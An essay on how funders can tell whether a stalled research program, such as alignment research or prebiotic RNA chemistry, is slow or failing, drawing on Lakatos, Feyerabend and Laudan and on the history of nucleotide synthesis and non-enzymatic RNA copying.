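# Judging Whether a Stalled Alignment Research Program Is Failing or Just Slow

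## What it means for a research program to be slow or to be failing

A research program is a series of projects that share a goal and a few core assumptions. Scientific research programs often run for years, and sometimes for decades, without reaching their goal. Suppose a foundation has funded one for eight years. The researchers have published steadily, trained students and ruled out some bad ideas, but they have no decisive result. The foundation must now decide whether to renew the grant, and the researchers must decide whether to commit more of their careers to the program.

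An alignment research program is stalled if people are working on it but it has not reached its result. It is easy to see that a program is stalled, but harder to tell whether it is slow or failing. A stalled program is *slow* if its chance of succeeding in time still justifies the money and effort it takes, and *failing* if it no longer does.

Some invented figures make the definition concrete. Five more years would cost $10 million, and the foundation values the result at $200 million. Renewal then pays if the new money raises the chance of getting the result in time by more than 5 percentage points, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. If the foundation expects a gain of 8 points, the program is slow. If it expects 3, the program is failing. In general the foundation should continue when

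Δp × V > C

where Δp is the increase in the chance of success by the date when somebody needs the result, V is the value of the result, and C is the cost, including whatever else the same people and money could have done.

Under this comparison, a program can be failing even if its ideas are correct. A program on course to succeed in 2060 is failing if its result will be useless after 2035. If that deadline moves earlier, a slow program can become a failing one even though nobody has learned anything new about the science. Two funders who value the result differently can also reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. The eight years of work so far matter only as evidence about Δp, which nobody can measure. Most arguments about stalled programs are really about how to estimate it.

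### Techniques, programs and fields

People ask whether a technique, a program, or a field is failing. A technique is one way of doing something, such as passing sparks through a particular mixture of gases. A program uses many techniques to pursue one goal, such as making the molecules of life under conditions that could have existed on the early Earth. A field contains several programs, often rivals, on the same subject.

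Evidence against a technique counts against the program only to the extent that the program has few others left. Similarly, the collapse of one program may do little harm to a field with five others, and may even help it by freeing researchers to work on those. Disputes become confused when one side is talking about a technique that has failed and the other about a field that is still viable, since both can be right.

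One route to a result can fail while the result stays reachable by another. This happened with the founding experiment of prebiotic chemistry, the search for how the molecules of life first formed.

### Miller's experiment

In 1953 Stanley Miller, a graduate student of the chemist Harold Urey at the University of Chicago, built a closed loop of glassware to imitate the early Earth. Water boiled in one flask, which represented the ocean. The vapor rose into a larger flask of methane, ammonia and hydrogen, the gases Urey thought had made up the early atmosphere. An electric discharge between two electrodes in that flask simulated lightning. A condenser cooled the mixture, and the droplets carried whatever had formed back to the boiling water. After about a week Miller analyzed the liquid and found amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

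Miller's apparatus quickly produced amino acids from simple gases, water and sparks, though nobody had designed it to assemble them step by step. This encouraged the hope that similar experiments might achieve the remaining steps to life. NASA's *Meta Musings on the Origins of Life* (2016), a report on a workshop of scientists and historians in Tokyo, dates the birth of prebiotic chemistry to this experiment. It also traces much of the idea to the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin, who had proposed that organic molecules accumulated on the early Earth and slowly grew more complex until some of them made up primitive life. Miller was testing only the early part of Oparin's scheme. In the same year, Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Over the following decades, molecular biology changed what an explanation of life's origin would have to include, and that explanation turned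 out to be further off than it had seemed after Miller's experiment.

Then the route came into doubt. Miller's mixture was rich in hydrogen and its compounds, which makes it easy for amino acids to form. Many geochemists later concluded that volcanoes would have given the early Earth an atmosphere mostly of carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and sparks in that mixture generally produce far fewer amino acids. If they are right, Miller's chemistry was sound but may have had little to do with the Earth's history. But amino acids could have reached the early Earth in other ways, and NASA notes that meteorites may have delivered a large variety of organic molecules. Modern instruments have also found a more complex mixture in Miller's leftover samples than he knew about.

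Researchers have not yet explained how life began. Cleaves (2020), in *The Origins of Life*, a review on the website of the John Templeton Foundation, which funds such work, opens with an admission by Miller and the chemist Leslie Orgel from 1974: "we do not know how life began". Cleaves, a former student of Miller's, thinks this is still true in many ways. The field has more models now, and more detailed ones, but no consensus on many of the central questions. Georgia Tech's course text *The Origins of Life* is harsher, and says the field still lacks a conceptual framework that would let it move forward. Miller's technique worked immediately, but the field it started has been stalled on its largest goal for some seventy years.

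### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. That last condition causes much of the difficulty. Developers train systems partly by rewarding answers that a human or another AI system judges to be good, which works only as far as the judge can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Researchers have tried very different approaches to this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, looked for a mathematical theory of safe agents. Other researchers have AI systems debate each other before a weaker judge, or use sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into parts a person can interpret.

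The two fields differ most in their deadlines. An explanation of how life began will be worth about as much in 2070 as in 2030, but an alignment method has to be ready before the systems that need it. The same pace of work could therefore mean that one program is slow and another is failing. Since nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive, alignment researchers can agree about the results of every experiment and still disagree about whether a program is failing.

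### Progressive and degenerating programs

Philosophers of science argued over a similar question, mostly about theories, in the 1960s and 1970s. Karl Popper had held that scientists should say in advance what observation would refute their theory, and abandon the theory if they make that observation. Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, objected that good scientists don't do this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, his followers knew that it did not properly explain the motion of the moon. They kept the theory anyway, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

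On this account, scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims, which in Newton's case are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" of further assumptions surrounds the core, such as assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets or how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists change something in the belt and leave the core alone. All programs do this, so patching alone cannot be a mark of failure, and a program has to be judged by whether its patches lead to new discoveries.

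A program is *progressive* if each new version of its theory predicts facts that the previous version did not, and observers confirm some of those predictions. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only adjust the theory to fit known facts, or if their new predictions keep turning out false. Lakatos also considered a program degenerating if its supporters reached a theory by unconnected repairs instead of following a coherent plan, even if that theory anticipated new facts.

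The favorite example is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that a comet seen in 1682 was on a long closed path and would return. Most people at the time regarded comets as warnings from God, or as bodies that passed once and never came back. Lakatos says Halley calculated the return to the minute, but Halley named only a year, 1758. The comet appeared that December, after both Halley and Newton had died. The prediction was still remarkable, and no rival theory could have produced it. Marxism was the contrasting case, because its followers explained only after the event why each prediction had failed, such as the one that revolution would come first in the most industrial countries.

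A fact can count as new even if it was already known. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory does not explain, and astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos came to accept an amendment by Elie Zahar, a colleague, under which a known fact also counts if nobody designed the core of the program to explain it. Einstein had been working on other problems, so Mercury's orbit counted. Outside physics too, a result that researchers did not build their method to produce is better evidence for the method than one they aimed for from the start.

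Mercury also shows how hard it is to apply the distinction at the time. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier had made the same kind of adjustment to the same protective belt both times, and nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which one would succeed.

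### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend thought this was a fatal weakness. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he pointed out that a degenerating stretch may be the beginning of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit. But any time limit is open to the complaint Lakatos had made against Popper, that it condemns theories too early: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standards, and they become what Feyerabend called a "verbal ornament".

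History offers some support. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the sun in 1543. If he was right, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift but could not detect it until 1838, when instruments had become good enough. Under a rule that allowed a century for the observation, they would have abandoned the theory in 1643, almost two centuries before the shift was detected. The example is weaker than it sounds, though, because by 1838 astronomers had long accepted the theory on other grounds. They were waiting for one missing result in a program that had produced many others, and a funder with a stalled program usually doesn't have those other results to rely on.

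A second case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is harder to discount, because the people who reached the verdict knew Lakatos's criteria best. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, argued that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. The verdict stood until 1987, when James Flynn published evidence of very large rises in scores from one generation to the next within the same populations. Heredity could not explain those rises, and the environmental program overtook its rival.

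Lakatos replied that Feyerabend, like Thomas Kuhn, who had made a similar complaint, was confusing appraisal with advice. Lakatos meant his criteria for judging how a program has done so far, not for deciding what a scientist should do next. In his view, scientists can rationally stay with a degenerating program until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as they don't deny "its poor public record" or deceive themselves about the risk.

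The reply up to this point leaves funders free to do as they like, but in the next paragraph Lakatos wrote that journal editors should generally refuse papers from degenerating programs, and added: "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." This is rather drastic advice. A lone theorist may be able to carry on in private without a grant, as he suggested, but a laboratory cannot. A footnote softens the advice by adding that such decisions take common sense and need a possibility of appeal. The advice still exposes Lakatos to the objection he was trying to escape, since a foundation that followed it in 1974 would have cut off the environmental research on IQ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem for Lakatos's method.

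A funder can partly avoid Feyerabend's objection. He was attacking the idea of a permanent standard of rationality, and no such standard can supply a time limit that isn't arbitrary. But a funder can base a limit on when somebody needs the result and how much another year would cost. The funder can then answer "Why not wait a little longer?" by saying that the money for another year would achieve more elsewhere. A funder who stops programs at long odds will still sometimes stop one that was about to recover, and may regret it even if the decision was right.

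### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and this distinction fits the funder's position best. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true and rely on it. To pursue it is to work on it, which a scientist can sensibly do without accepting it. If scientists worked only on theories they accepted, it is hard to see how any new theory could begin, because at first it will nearly always have less to show than the established one.

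Laudan judged theories by how well they solve problems. For him, acceptance depends on how effective a body of theory is now, and pursuit depends on how fast it is improving. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), he held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition, his term for something close to Lakatos's program, if it is progressing faster than any rival. Suppose, crudely, that an old tradition has solved a hundred problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved five and solves three more each year. A scientist should rely on the old tradition but might well work on the new one.

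A grant pays for future work, so the foundation is deciding whether the program is worth pursuing. A reviewer who writes "I do not believe the core assumption" is saying whether to accept that assumption, and the foundation might still be right to fund the work. In the invented case above, a gain of 8 points was enough, so the foundation could renew the grant while expecting the program to fail. Conversely, if little remains to find out about a theory, being almost certain that it is true is no reason to fund more research on it.

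Laudan's rule does not settle whether a funder should renew a program. Von Eckardt criticizes the rule with cognitive science in mind, at a time when people disputed whether that field was worth pursuing. For a funder, the most obvious gap is that a rate of progress leaves out how much the work costs, how valuable the result would be and when it would arrive. A program may be improving faster than all its rivals and still be certain to arrive too late. The slowest program may be worth keeping because it is cheap and would succeed in just those circumstances where the others fail.

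Measuring a program's progress also requires deciding which problems to count. Rudolf Carnap, a leading twentieth-century philosopher, set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. This was a project in logic, so it could not be judged by whether it predicted new facts about the world. Lakatos looked instead at what had happened to its problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's work kept generating smaller problems, some of which he solved, and these generated still smaller ones, until an inquiry into scientific knowledge had turned into technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos was a hostile judge, and the common verdict was that Carnap had won his long argument with Popper. But the pattern is easy to recognize in other fields, and it makes the rate of progress hard to measure, since a simple count of solved problems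 would have suggested that Carnap's program was doing very well.

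## Making the building blocks of RNA, 1960 to today

By 2004 prebiotic chemists also had a long list of solved problems, and a funder who counted them would have been encouraged. Many of these problems concerned RNA, a chain molecule closely related to DNA. The links of the chain are nucleotides, each made of a base, the sugar ribose and a phosphate. Chemists could suggest how the early Earth might have supplied each of these parts, but they could not join them in any way that looked plausible outside a laboratory.

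In a modern cell, proteins copy the DNA and RNA, which carry the instructions for making the proteins, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. In the late 1960s Carl Woese, Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that RNA had once done both jobs. In *Prebiotic Chemistry and the Origin of the RNA World*, Orgel (2004) thought it almost certain that life had passed through such an "RNA world", largely because biologists had found RNA molecules that speed up reactions as enzymes do. But the first nucleotides had to form before there was any life to make them. Orgel had worked on this problem since the 1960s, so he was about as well informed a reviewer as a funder could have found in 2004.

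### Joining ribose to a base

The obvious plan was to make the parts separately and then join them. In 1861 the Russian chemist Alexander Butlerov had found that formaldehyde in alkaline solution turns into a mixture of sugars, including a little ribose. In 1960 Juan Oró reported that adenine, one of RNA's four bases, forms when a solution of ammonium cyanide boils. Chemists later made a second base, cytosine, from urea and cyanoacetylene, a compound that forms when sparks pass through nitrogen and methane. Cytosine reacts with water to give a third base, uracil. Chemists also found small amounts of the fourth, guanine, among the products of cyanide reactions.

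The plan also suited the way chemists learn to think. John Sutherland, the British chemist who later found another way, explained in Mètode's *Interview with John Sutherland* that organic chemists plan a synthesis by mentally cutting the target molecule into smaller pieces. A nucleotide is visibly made of a phosphate, a sugar and a base, so the obvious first cuts are between them.

Ribose and the bases hardly react with each other. Joining them releases a molecule of water, and in water such reactions tend to run backwards. Adenine and guanine, the two *purines*, also have several nitrogen atoms that can attach to the sugar, and only one is the right one. The best purine yield Orgel gave was 8%, which chemists got by heating ribose with the salts in seawater and hypoxanthine, which is not one of the four standard bases. With adenine the yield was at most 3%. Nobody had reported any direct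 reaction between ribose and cytosine or uracil, the two *pyrimidines*.

These experiments started from pure ribose, which the early Earth would not have had. Butlerov's reaction normally gives less than 1% ribose (Biscans 2018, *Exploring the Emergence of RNA Nucleosides and Nucleotides on the Early Earth*). If 1% of the formaldehyde became ribose, and 3% of that ribose then joined to adenine, the overall yield would be 0.03%. This estimate does not include the scarcity of adenine. Orgel thought the most plausible source of adenine was cyanide concentrated by freezing water, which gave yields of 0.004% to 0.02%. Adding the phosphate was easier, but the reactions that did it well attached phosphates in several places and gave a complex mixture.

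### Building the base on the sugar

Orgel had already tried a different approach in 1970, when he and Robert Sanchez started with ready-made ribose and built cytosine on it in stages. Ribose reacts with cyanamide, a small nitrogen compound, to give ribose aminooxazoline, in which one of the base's future nitrogen atoms is already attached to the sugar. Cyanoacetylene then supplies the rest of the base, and water breaks an extra bridge between base and sugar. The result is cytidine, the combination of cytosine and ribose that chemists could not make directly.

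But the base was on the wrong face of the sugar ring. Ultraviolet light could move it to the right one, but the yield of this last step was only 5% according to Orgel, and 4% according to Tsanakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2017) in *A new and potentially prebiotic α-cytidine derivative*. The light destroyed most of the remaining material. The route also needed a supply of ribose, which nobody had.

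With arabinose, a sugar identical to ribose except that one group, on the second carbon atom, points the other way, Sanchez and Orgel's reactions put the base on the correct face but attached it to the wrong sugar. In 1971 Tapiero and Nagyvary found that a phosphate on the arabinose compound's third carbon can turn the arabinose into ribose by attacking the second carbon and breaking the bridge there. They had prepared their starting compound by ordinary laboratory methods, so they could only speculate that something similar had happened on the early Earth.

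More than thirty years passed before anyone combined these findings. In 2003 Sutherland's group made a cytosine nucleotide in water, starting from cyanamide, cyanoacetylene and arabinose with a phosphate already attached.

### Orgel's assessment in 2004

In his review, Orgel said the 2003 result suggested that a prebiotic synthesis of the pyrimidine nucleotides might be possible, but he pointed out that nobody knew where the arabinose phosphate would have come from.

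His overall conclusion was gloomier. He wrote that there was "no convincing, prebiotic total synthesis of any of the nucleotides". Chemists had demonstrated many of the individual steps, but few gave high yields, and those that did tended to produce complex mixtures. Any such synthesis would also produce two mirror-image forms of each nucleotide, and life uses only one.

Orgel said the search was "not hopeless", mainly because of Geoffrey Zubay's work. Using lead as a catalyst, Zubay had turned more than 30% of his formaldehyde into a mixture of ribose and its close relatives. He also had preliminary evidence that ribose with extra phosphates on it might join to a base. Both results were improvements to the old plan of joining finished parts. But later in the review, Orgel said that he and many others thought a convincing prebiotic synthesis of RNA was unlikely ever to appear.

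Orgel thought the idea that RNA had replaced a simpler genetic molecule deserved serious study. Chemists had already made candidates such as TNA, which uses a smaller sugar, and PNA, which has a backbone without sugar or phosphate. Zimmer (2009), writing in *Science*, reported that researchers had turned to these molecules because of the failure to make RNA. Orgel admitted that nobody had described a convincing predecessor to RNA either. He did not claim to know where the next important advance would come from, but he expected the search for simpler genetic molecules to grow. He also expected more work on minerals as catalysts, with chemists testing each important reaction on tens or hundreds of samples.

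### The synthesis of 2009

Five years later Matthew Powner, Béatrice Gerland and John Sutherland made both pyrimidine nucleotides without using free ribose or a free base at any stage. They described the method in *Synthesis of activated pyrimidine ribonucleotides in prebiotically plausible conditions* (2009). Their starting materials were cyanamide, cyanoacetylene, phosphate and two very small sugars, glycolaldehyde and glyceraldehyde. Patel, Percivalle and colleagues (2015), in *Common origins of RNA, protein and lipid precursors in a cyanosulfidic protometabolism*, a later paper from Sutherland's group, set out the sequence:

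1. Glycolaldehyde, which has two carbon atoms, reacts with cyanamide to form 2-aminooxazole. This small ring contains part of the future sugar and part of the future base.
2. 2-aminooxazole reacts with glyceraldehyde, which supplies the sugar's other three carbons. The result is a mixture that includes arabinose aminooxazoline.
3. Cyanoacetylene adds the rest of the base to the arabinose aminooxazoline, leaving a bridge between base and sugar.
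4. Heating with phosphate and urea breaks the bridge, attaches the phosphate and turns the arabinose into ribose. The product is a cytosine nucleotide.
5. Ultraviolet light converts some of this into the uracil nucleotide and destroys unwanted by-products.

Step 1 forms the bond that chemists had been unable to make between ribose and a base, before either the sugar or the base exists. The yields are also much higher than the old ones. Biscans gives about 90% for step 1 and over 90% for step 3.

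Those yields depend on phosphate. It becomes part of the molecule only in step 4, so chemists following the old plan had left it until last. When Powner and his colleagues included it from the start, it acted as a catalyst in the early steps and kept the acidity steady. Step 1 also produces, as a by-product, the urea needed for step 4. A chemist who tested each reaction separately with pure ingredients, which is normally good practice, would have missed both the early role of phosphate and the source of urea.

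Steps 3 and 4 are recognizably the arabinose reactions of 1970 and the correction of 1971. The main advance was in steps 1 and 2, which produce the arabinose compound without using arabinose. This filled roughly the gap that Orgel had identified in the 2003 result.

Sutherland told Van Noorden (2009), in *RNA world easier to make*, that "it took us 12 years to find it", so his search must have begun around 1997 and was more than halfway through when Orgel wrote his review. In the Mètode interview, he suggested that Orgel and Stanley Miller had not found it first because they did not approach the problem as a classically trained organic chemist would, by trying the obvious cuts and looking for others when those failed. This is a little unfair to Orgel, who had abandoned one of the obvious cuts in 1970 when he built the base on the sugar, though he still assumed that the sugar had to come first.

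The ribose version of the 1970 route also proved workable, after looking like a dead end for over forty years. Xu, Tsanakopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *A prebiotically plausible synthesis of pyrimidine β-ribonucleosides and their phosphate derivatives*, replaced one oxygen atom in the base with sulfur before shining the ultraviolet light on it. This made the step that had stuck at about 5% "extraordinarily efficient", in their words. Heating the product with phosphate and urea then put the oxygen back. They again avoided the need for free ribose by making the starting compound from 2-aminooxazole and glyceraldehyde, which improved its supply.

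### The purines

RNA needs four bases, and the 2009 synthesis provided two. Just after that success, Sutherland, who knew the chemistry best, told Van Noorden that he expected to make the purine nucleotides, which contain the other two, next by a similar approach. Eight years later Tsanakopoulou and colleagues, Sutherland among them, wrote that one such line of thinking had "not (yet)" produced them.

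Powner, by then running his own group, made partial progress in 2017. He told Synform, a chemistry magazine, that earlier syntheses had accounted for either the pyrimidines or the purines, but not both together. Two recipes that need different conditions do not explain how all four nucleotides ended up in the same place. In *Divergent prebiotic synthesis of pyrimidine and 8-oxo-purine ribonucleotides*, his group made both kinds from one starting structure, but the purines had an extra oxygen atom. The hope was that early RNA had used these "8-oxo-purines", or that some further reaction would remove the oxygen.

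That hope soon faded, because Jack Szostak's laboratory, which studies how RNA might copy itself without enzymes, found that 8-oxo-purines work poorly in the copying reaction. Inosine works well, and Szostak's group came to think it was the more likely early component, according to the 2019 paper *Making Molecules with Clay*. Inosine is ribose joined to hypoxanthine, which had given the best yield, 8%, in the experiments Orgel reviewed.

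Powner's group then made a complete set of four building blocks in 2018, but on arabinose instead of ribose. Roberts, Szabla and colleagues noted in *Selective prebiotic conversion of pyrimidine and purine anhydronucleosides* (2018) that nobody had previously made all four together for any genetic molecule.

Thomas Carell's group in Munich made the full set of RNA building blocks in 2019. Carell told Synform that many groups had failed to do this since Orgel's work in the 1970s. His method is closer to the old plan than to Sutherland's because it starts from ribose. But it joins the ribose to a formamidopyrimidine, roughly a purine with one of its two rings still open, which reacts far more readily than a finished purine and attaches at the correct nitrogen. The second ring closes afterwards. Pianowski (2026), in *Approaching life in a test tube with prebiotic chemistry*, describes how the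 group later added a matching route to the pyrimidines, so that all four building blocks form under the same conditions, in a mixture that repeatedly dries out and gets wet again.

Another laboratory made the purines ten years after Sutherland's forecast, using a different approach. In a 2021 interview, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *From the scientist's view*, Sutherland called the five-year research plans that funders ask for "a bit of a sort of a joke", because researchers write them and then do something completely different. His own record supports this, since he wrongly predicted how the next result would come, even though he had been right to persist for twelve years without the previous one.

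Some chemists have meanwhile gone back to joining ready-made bases and sugars. Kim and Kim (2019), in *A Prebiotic Synthesis of Canonical Pyrimidine and Purine Ribonucleotides*, reported that free bases of both kinds will join to a sugar that already carries a phosphate in a ring. Zubay's preliminary experiments had hinted at something similar. In 2025 *Possible Enantioseparation of Racemic Ribose on Chiral Surface* listed several such reports, including reactions in tiny water droplets, and concluded that ribose is a plausible ingredient. Pianowski, reviewing the field in October 2026, still finds no efficient conditions for joining the usual bases and sugars. These views differ little, since a reaction can be possible and still give very little product. But chemists have now reported examples of the direct reaction for pyrimidines, which had none in 2004.

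### Objections to the new routes

In 2009 Szostak wrote that the pyrimidine synthesis "will stand for years as one of the great advances in prebiotic chemistry". Robert Shapiro, a chemist at New York University, said the results "have nothing to do with the origin of life on Earth whatsoever". Scientific American's *Life began in a flash* quoted both men in the same week. Shapiro did not dispute the chemistry, but he objected to drawing conclusions about the early Earth from a modern laboratory, where a chemist chooses the ingredients and controls every step.

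The clearest example is the order in which the ingredients arrive. Cyanamide has to react with glycolaldehyde before glyceraldehyde is present. When Sutherland's group mixed all three, the cyanamide reacted with both sugars and gave a one-to-one mixture of products. They acknowledged in *Detection of Potential TNA and RNA Nucleoside Precursors in a Prebiotic Mixture* (2013) that the first step therefore had to happen in a different place or at a different time from the second.

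Sutherland first replied that small, controlled steps were just a practical way to begin. He told Van Noorden that his ultimate goal was to get a living system from a single pot, and added, "We can pull this off." In the later Mètode interview, he conceded that his group had tried to make the building blocks in one pot and that it did not work. He now argued that the steps need only reasonable changes in the environment.

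Patel and colleagues proposed an environment of this kind. A meteorite impact leaves cyanide, which dissolves in surface water and combines with iron. The water evaporates, and heat from another impact or from below bakes the remaining salts. Later, rain runs over the deposits in streams, each dissolving different chemicals in a different order, while sunlight supplies the ultraviolet. The arabinose compound could then form where two streams meet. The scheme is ingenious, but the group worked backwards to it from what the chemistry required, so its fit with the chemistry is not independent evidence. Pianowski thinks this way of making nucleotides is sensitive to the particular conditions chosen, and asks for much more work on how fast the competing reactions run.

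A chemical remedy would be stronger evidence than a geological story, and there has been some progress toward one. When added to the mixture, 2-aminothiazole, a close relative of 2-aminooxazole, temporarily binds some of the ingredients and makes the chemistry much more selective. But Sutherland's chemistry also produces nucleotides that RNA does not use. In *Constraints on the emergence of RNA through non-templated primer extension* (2024), Szostak's group points out that arabinose nucleotides take fewer steps to make than ribose ones and form over a wider range of acidity. An early pond would probably have contained both.

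The mirror-image problem is also only partly solved. Orgel had explained that nucleotides of the wrong mirror form not only waste material but also interfere with the copying of RNA. Ribose aminooxazoline helps somewhat because it crystallizes out of the mixture, and its crystals can enlarge a small excess of one mirror form over the other, but something else has to provide that initial excess. The arabinose compound used in 2009 does not crystallize out in the same way, so this advantage belongs mainly to the rescued ribose route.

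Steven Benner, who studies the origin of life at a research foundation in Florida, told Van Noorden about a more general difficulty. However convincing an experiment is, nobody can go back and check whether the same thing happened on the early Earth. Sutherland hoped to answer this with a synthesis "so coincidental that one would have to believe it".

When Sutherland's group looked for a way to make the two small sugars from hydrogen cyanide, the reactions also produced the precursors of four amino acids that proteins use. This by-product is the best candidate so far, and it counts as a new fact by the standard Lakatos took from Zahar, because nobody had designed the method to produce it. The group then extended the chemistry to the precursors of eight more amino acids and of a component of cell membranes. These later results are less surprising, because the researchers were looking for them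 and said so. They still bear on Shapiro's objection, since a single source of cyanide would explain several kinds of molecule at once. Whether success under controlled laboratory conditions is good evidence about the early Earth is part of a wider dispute about the field.

### A funder with the 2004 review in hand

A foundation that used Orgel's review to decide what to support in 2004 would probably have stopped funding attempts to heat ribose with finished bases. That would have been a sensible decision about the technique, which had given yields of 8%, 3% and nothing and is still inefficient today. The foundation might then have moved its money to mineral catalysts and simpler genetic molecules, and could easily have abandoned the whole search for nucleotides because one way of making them had failed. So far, the simpler molecules have not justified such a switch. Pianowski describes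 the evidence that PNA, one of them, could have formed on the early Earth as scarce at best.

The review also contained evidence for the opposite conclusion, in a few lines about the 2003 experiment. The rest of the old plan had low yields at almost every stage, so fixing any one of them would not have been enough. Sutherland's group had a working reaction and lacked only a source for one ingredient. A funder who asked each group exactly what it still needed to make a nucleotide would have noticed this difference, though nobody could have known that the problem would be solved within five years.

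A grant to a small group could have been justified despite Orgel's pessimism. Small groups cost little, so even a slight increase in the chance of a convincing nucleotide synthesis could have been worth the money. A large program would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

The length of the grant would also have mattered. A five-year grant made in mid-2004 would have been about to expire when the synthesis appeared in May 2009. A three-year grant would have come up for renewal in 2007, ten years into Sutherland's search, when the foundation would have seen some promising reactions but no nucleotide made from simple ingredients.

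## RNA that copies RNA, 1968 to 2026

An RNA world needed nucleotides, and it also needed some RNA that copied RNA, accurately enough for useful sequences to survive but with enough mistakes for natural selection to work on. In 1968 Orgel pointed out that RNA looks suited to this because any strand can act as a template for a second one. Researchers have been trying ever since to make an RNA molecule that copies itself, and they have come close but have not succeeded.

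The four nucleotides of RNA pair up, A with U and G with C. If free nucleotides line up opposite their partners on a strand and join together, they form a second strand, the *complement* of the first. Copying the complement gives back the original. Self-copying therefore takes two syntheses, and the strands have to separate in between. Most experiments cover only part of one synthesis. Researchers attach a short starter strand, or *primer*, to one end of the template and measure how many nucleotides they can add to it.

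### Copying without enzymes

Orgel and his students tried to do the copying with chemistry alone, using *activated* nucleotides, which carry an extra chemical group that makes them reactive. In *The eightfold path to non-enzymatic RNA replication*, Szostak (2012) highlights one of their best results, a full-length complement of a 14-letter template, published in 1987. The yield was under 2%, and the template contained only G and C, which pair more tightly than A and U.

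Szostak had begun with ribozymes. He told Our Narratives' *When Chemistry Became Biology* that their growing complexity made his group ask whether life might have started with something simpler, and this led him back to Orgel's approach. In 2012 he named eight problems that stood in the way of repeated copying inside a *protocell*, a membrane bubble that serves as a model of the first cells:

1. Nucleotides can join through either of two positions on the sugar, so the copies contain a mixture of right and wrong links.
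2. Long double strands of RNA are very hard to separate, even by heating.
3. The copies contain too many errors.
4. Copying takes days, and the template and nucleotides break down about as fast.
5. Activated nucleotides lose their extra group in water, and the reagents that restore it also damage RNA.
6. The reaction needs a lot of magnesium, which breaks down RNA and disrupts membranes made of fatty acids.
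7. Primers are too big to enter a protocell, so copying has to start without a supply of them.
8. Separated strands pair up again much faster than the chemistry can copy them.

Szostak thought that all eight problems might have fairly simple solutions. By a strict standard, none has clearly been solved in the fourteen years since, though several look less difficult. The first may never have been a serious obstacle, because Szostak expected some ribozymes to tolerate wrong links. The fifth and sixth have solutions that work in the laboratory. In the slides *Information at the Dawn of Life*, Szostak (2026) shows a way to reactivate nucleotides with compounds called isonitriles and adds, "This works, but is there a better way?" Citrate protects membranes from magnesium, but simple chemistry on the early Earth would have made too little citrate, and Szostak still considers that problem open.

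Accuracy has clearly improved. In 2012 chemical copying got about 17% of letters wrong. The 2026 slides give 5.9% at 4 °C, or 4.8% for templates that never have two letters from the pair A and U next to each other. Szostak wants 1% to 2%. His target comes from a rule of thumb named after the chemist Manfred Eigen, under which the longest sequence that copying can preserve is roughly

L = 1/µ

where µ is the error rate per letter. An error rate of 5.9% gives a limit of about 17 letters. The smallest highly active ribozymes have about 50 letters. Szostak assumed that only half of these need to be exactly right, but full replication copies each of them twice, so the tolerable error rate is about 1 in 50.

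A wrong letter also slows the next addition, so the strands finished first tend to be the most accurate. In one of Szostak's experiments, the error rate at the first added letter was 12% overall but only 0.83% in strands where a correct letter followed. This helps less than it seems to because the same effect leaves behind many unfinished strands that end in an error, as Higgs (2026) points out in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*

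Szostak's group has a single proposal for the second, seventh and eighth problems, the *virtual circular genome*. The protocell holds many short, overlapping fragments of both strands, which together cover a sequence with no beginning or end, though no single molecule contains all of it. Any fragment can act as a primer on another and grow by a letter or two. Warming easily separates such short pairs, and when the mixture cools, the fragments pair in new combinations and grow again. In November 2025, according to CASW's *Jack Szostak on the origin of life*, the group was still testing whether this works in protocells.

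Higgs, a physicist who models early replication on computers, has found a new difficulty with the proposal. If a short run of letters occurs twice in the sequence, fragments pair up in the wrong places and scramble the information, even if the copying is perfect. Under the most favorable assumptions, his simulations barely preserved a 44-letter sequence that encodes a small ribozyme. He says no one has yet clearly demonstrated sustained replication without enzymes over several generations.

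A funder who judged this program only by the length of its copies would have recorded a decline and missed the progress. By 2020 the longest mixed template that chemists could copy in solution was 7 letters, according to *Template-Directed Copying of RNA by Non-enzymatic Ligation*, half the length Orgel's group had copied in 1987. But the newer templates could contain all four letters. In *Nonenzymatic copying of RNA templates containing all four letters* (2016), Prywes, Blain and colleagues copied such templates in a single mixture by adding short activated strands that speed up the reaction.

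Counting solved obstacles would have been misleading too, because the obstacles affect one another. For example, wrong links make double strands easier to separate, so a chemist who eliminated them would make separation harder.

### The class I ligase and its descendants

The other approach is to find a ribozyme that copies RNA. Biologists find new ribozymes by *in vitro selection*, a technique that Szostak's group helped develop in 1990. They make a huge pool of random RNA sequences, keep the molecules that carry out a chosen reaction, multiply those with protein enzymes, and repeat, often with a harder test.

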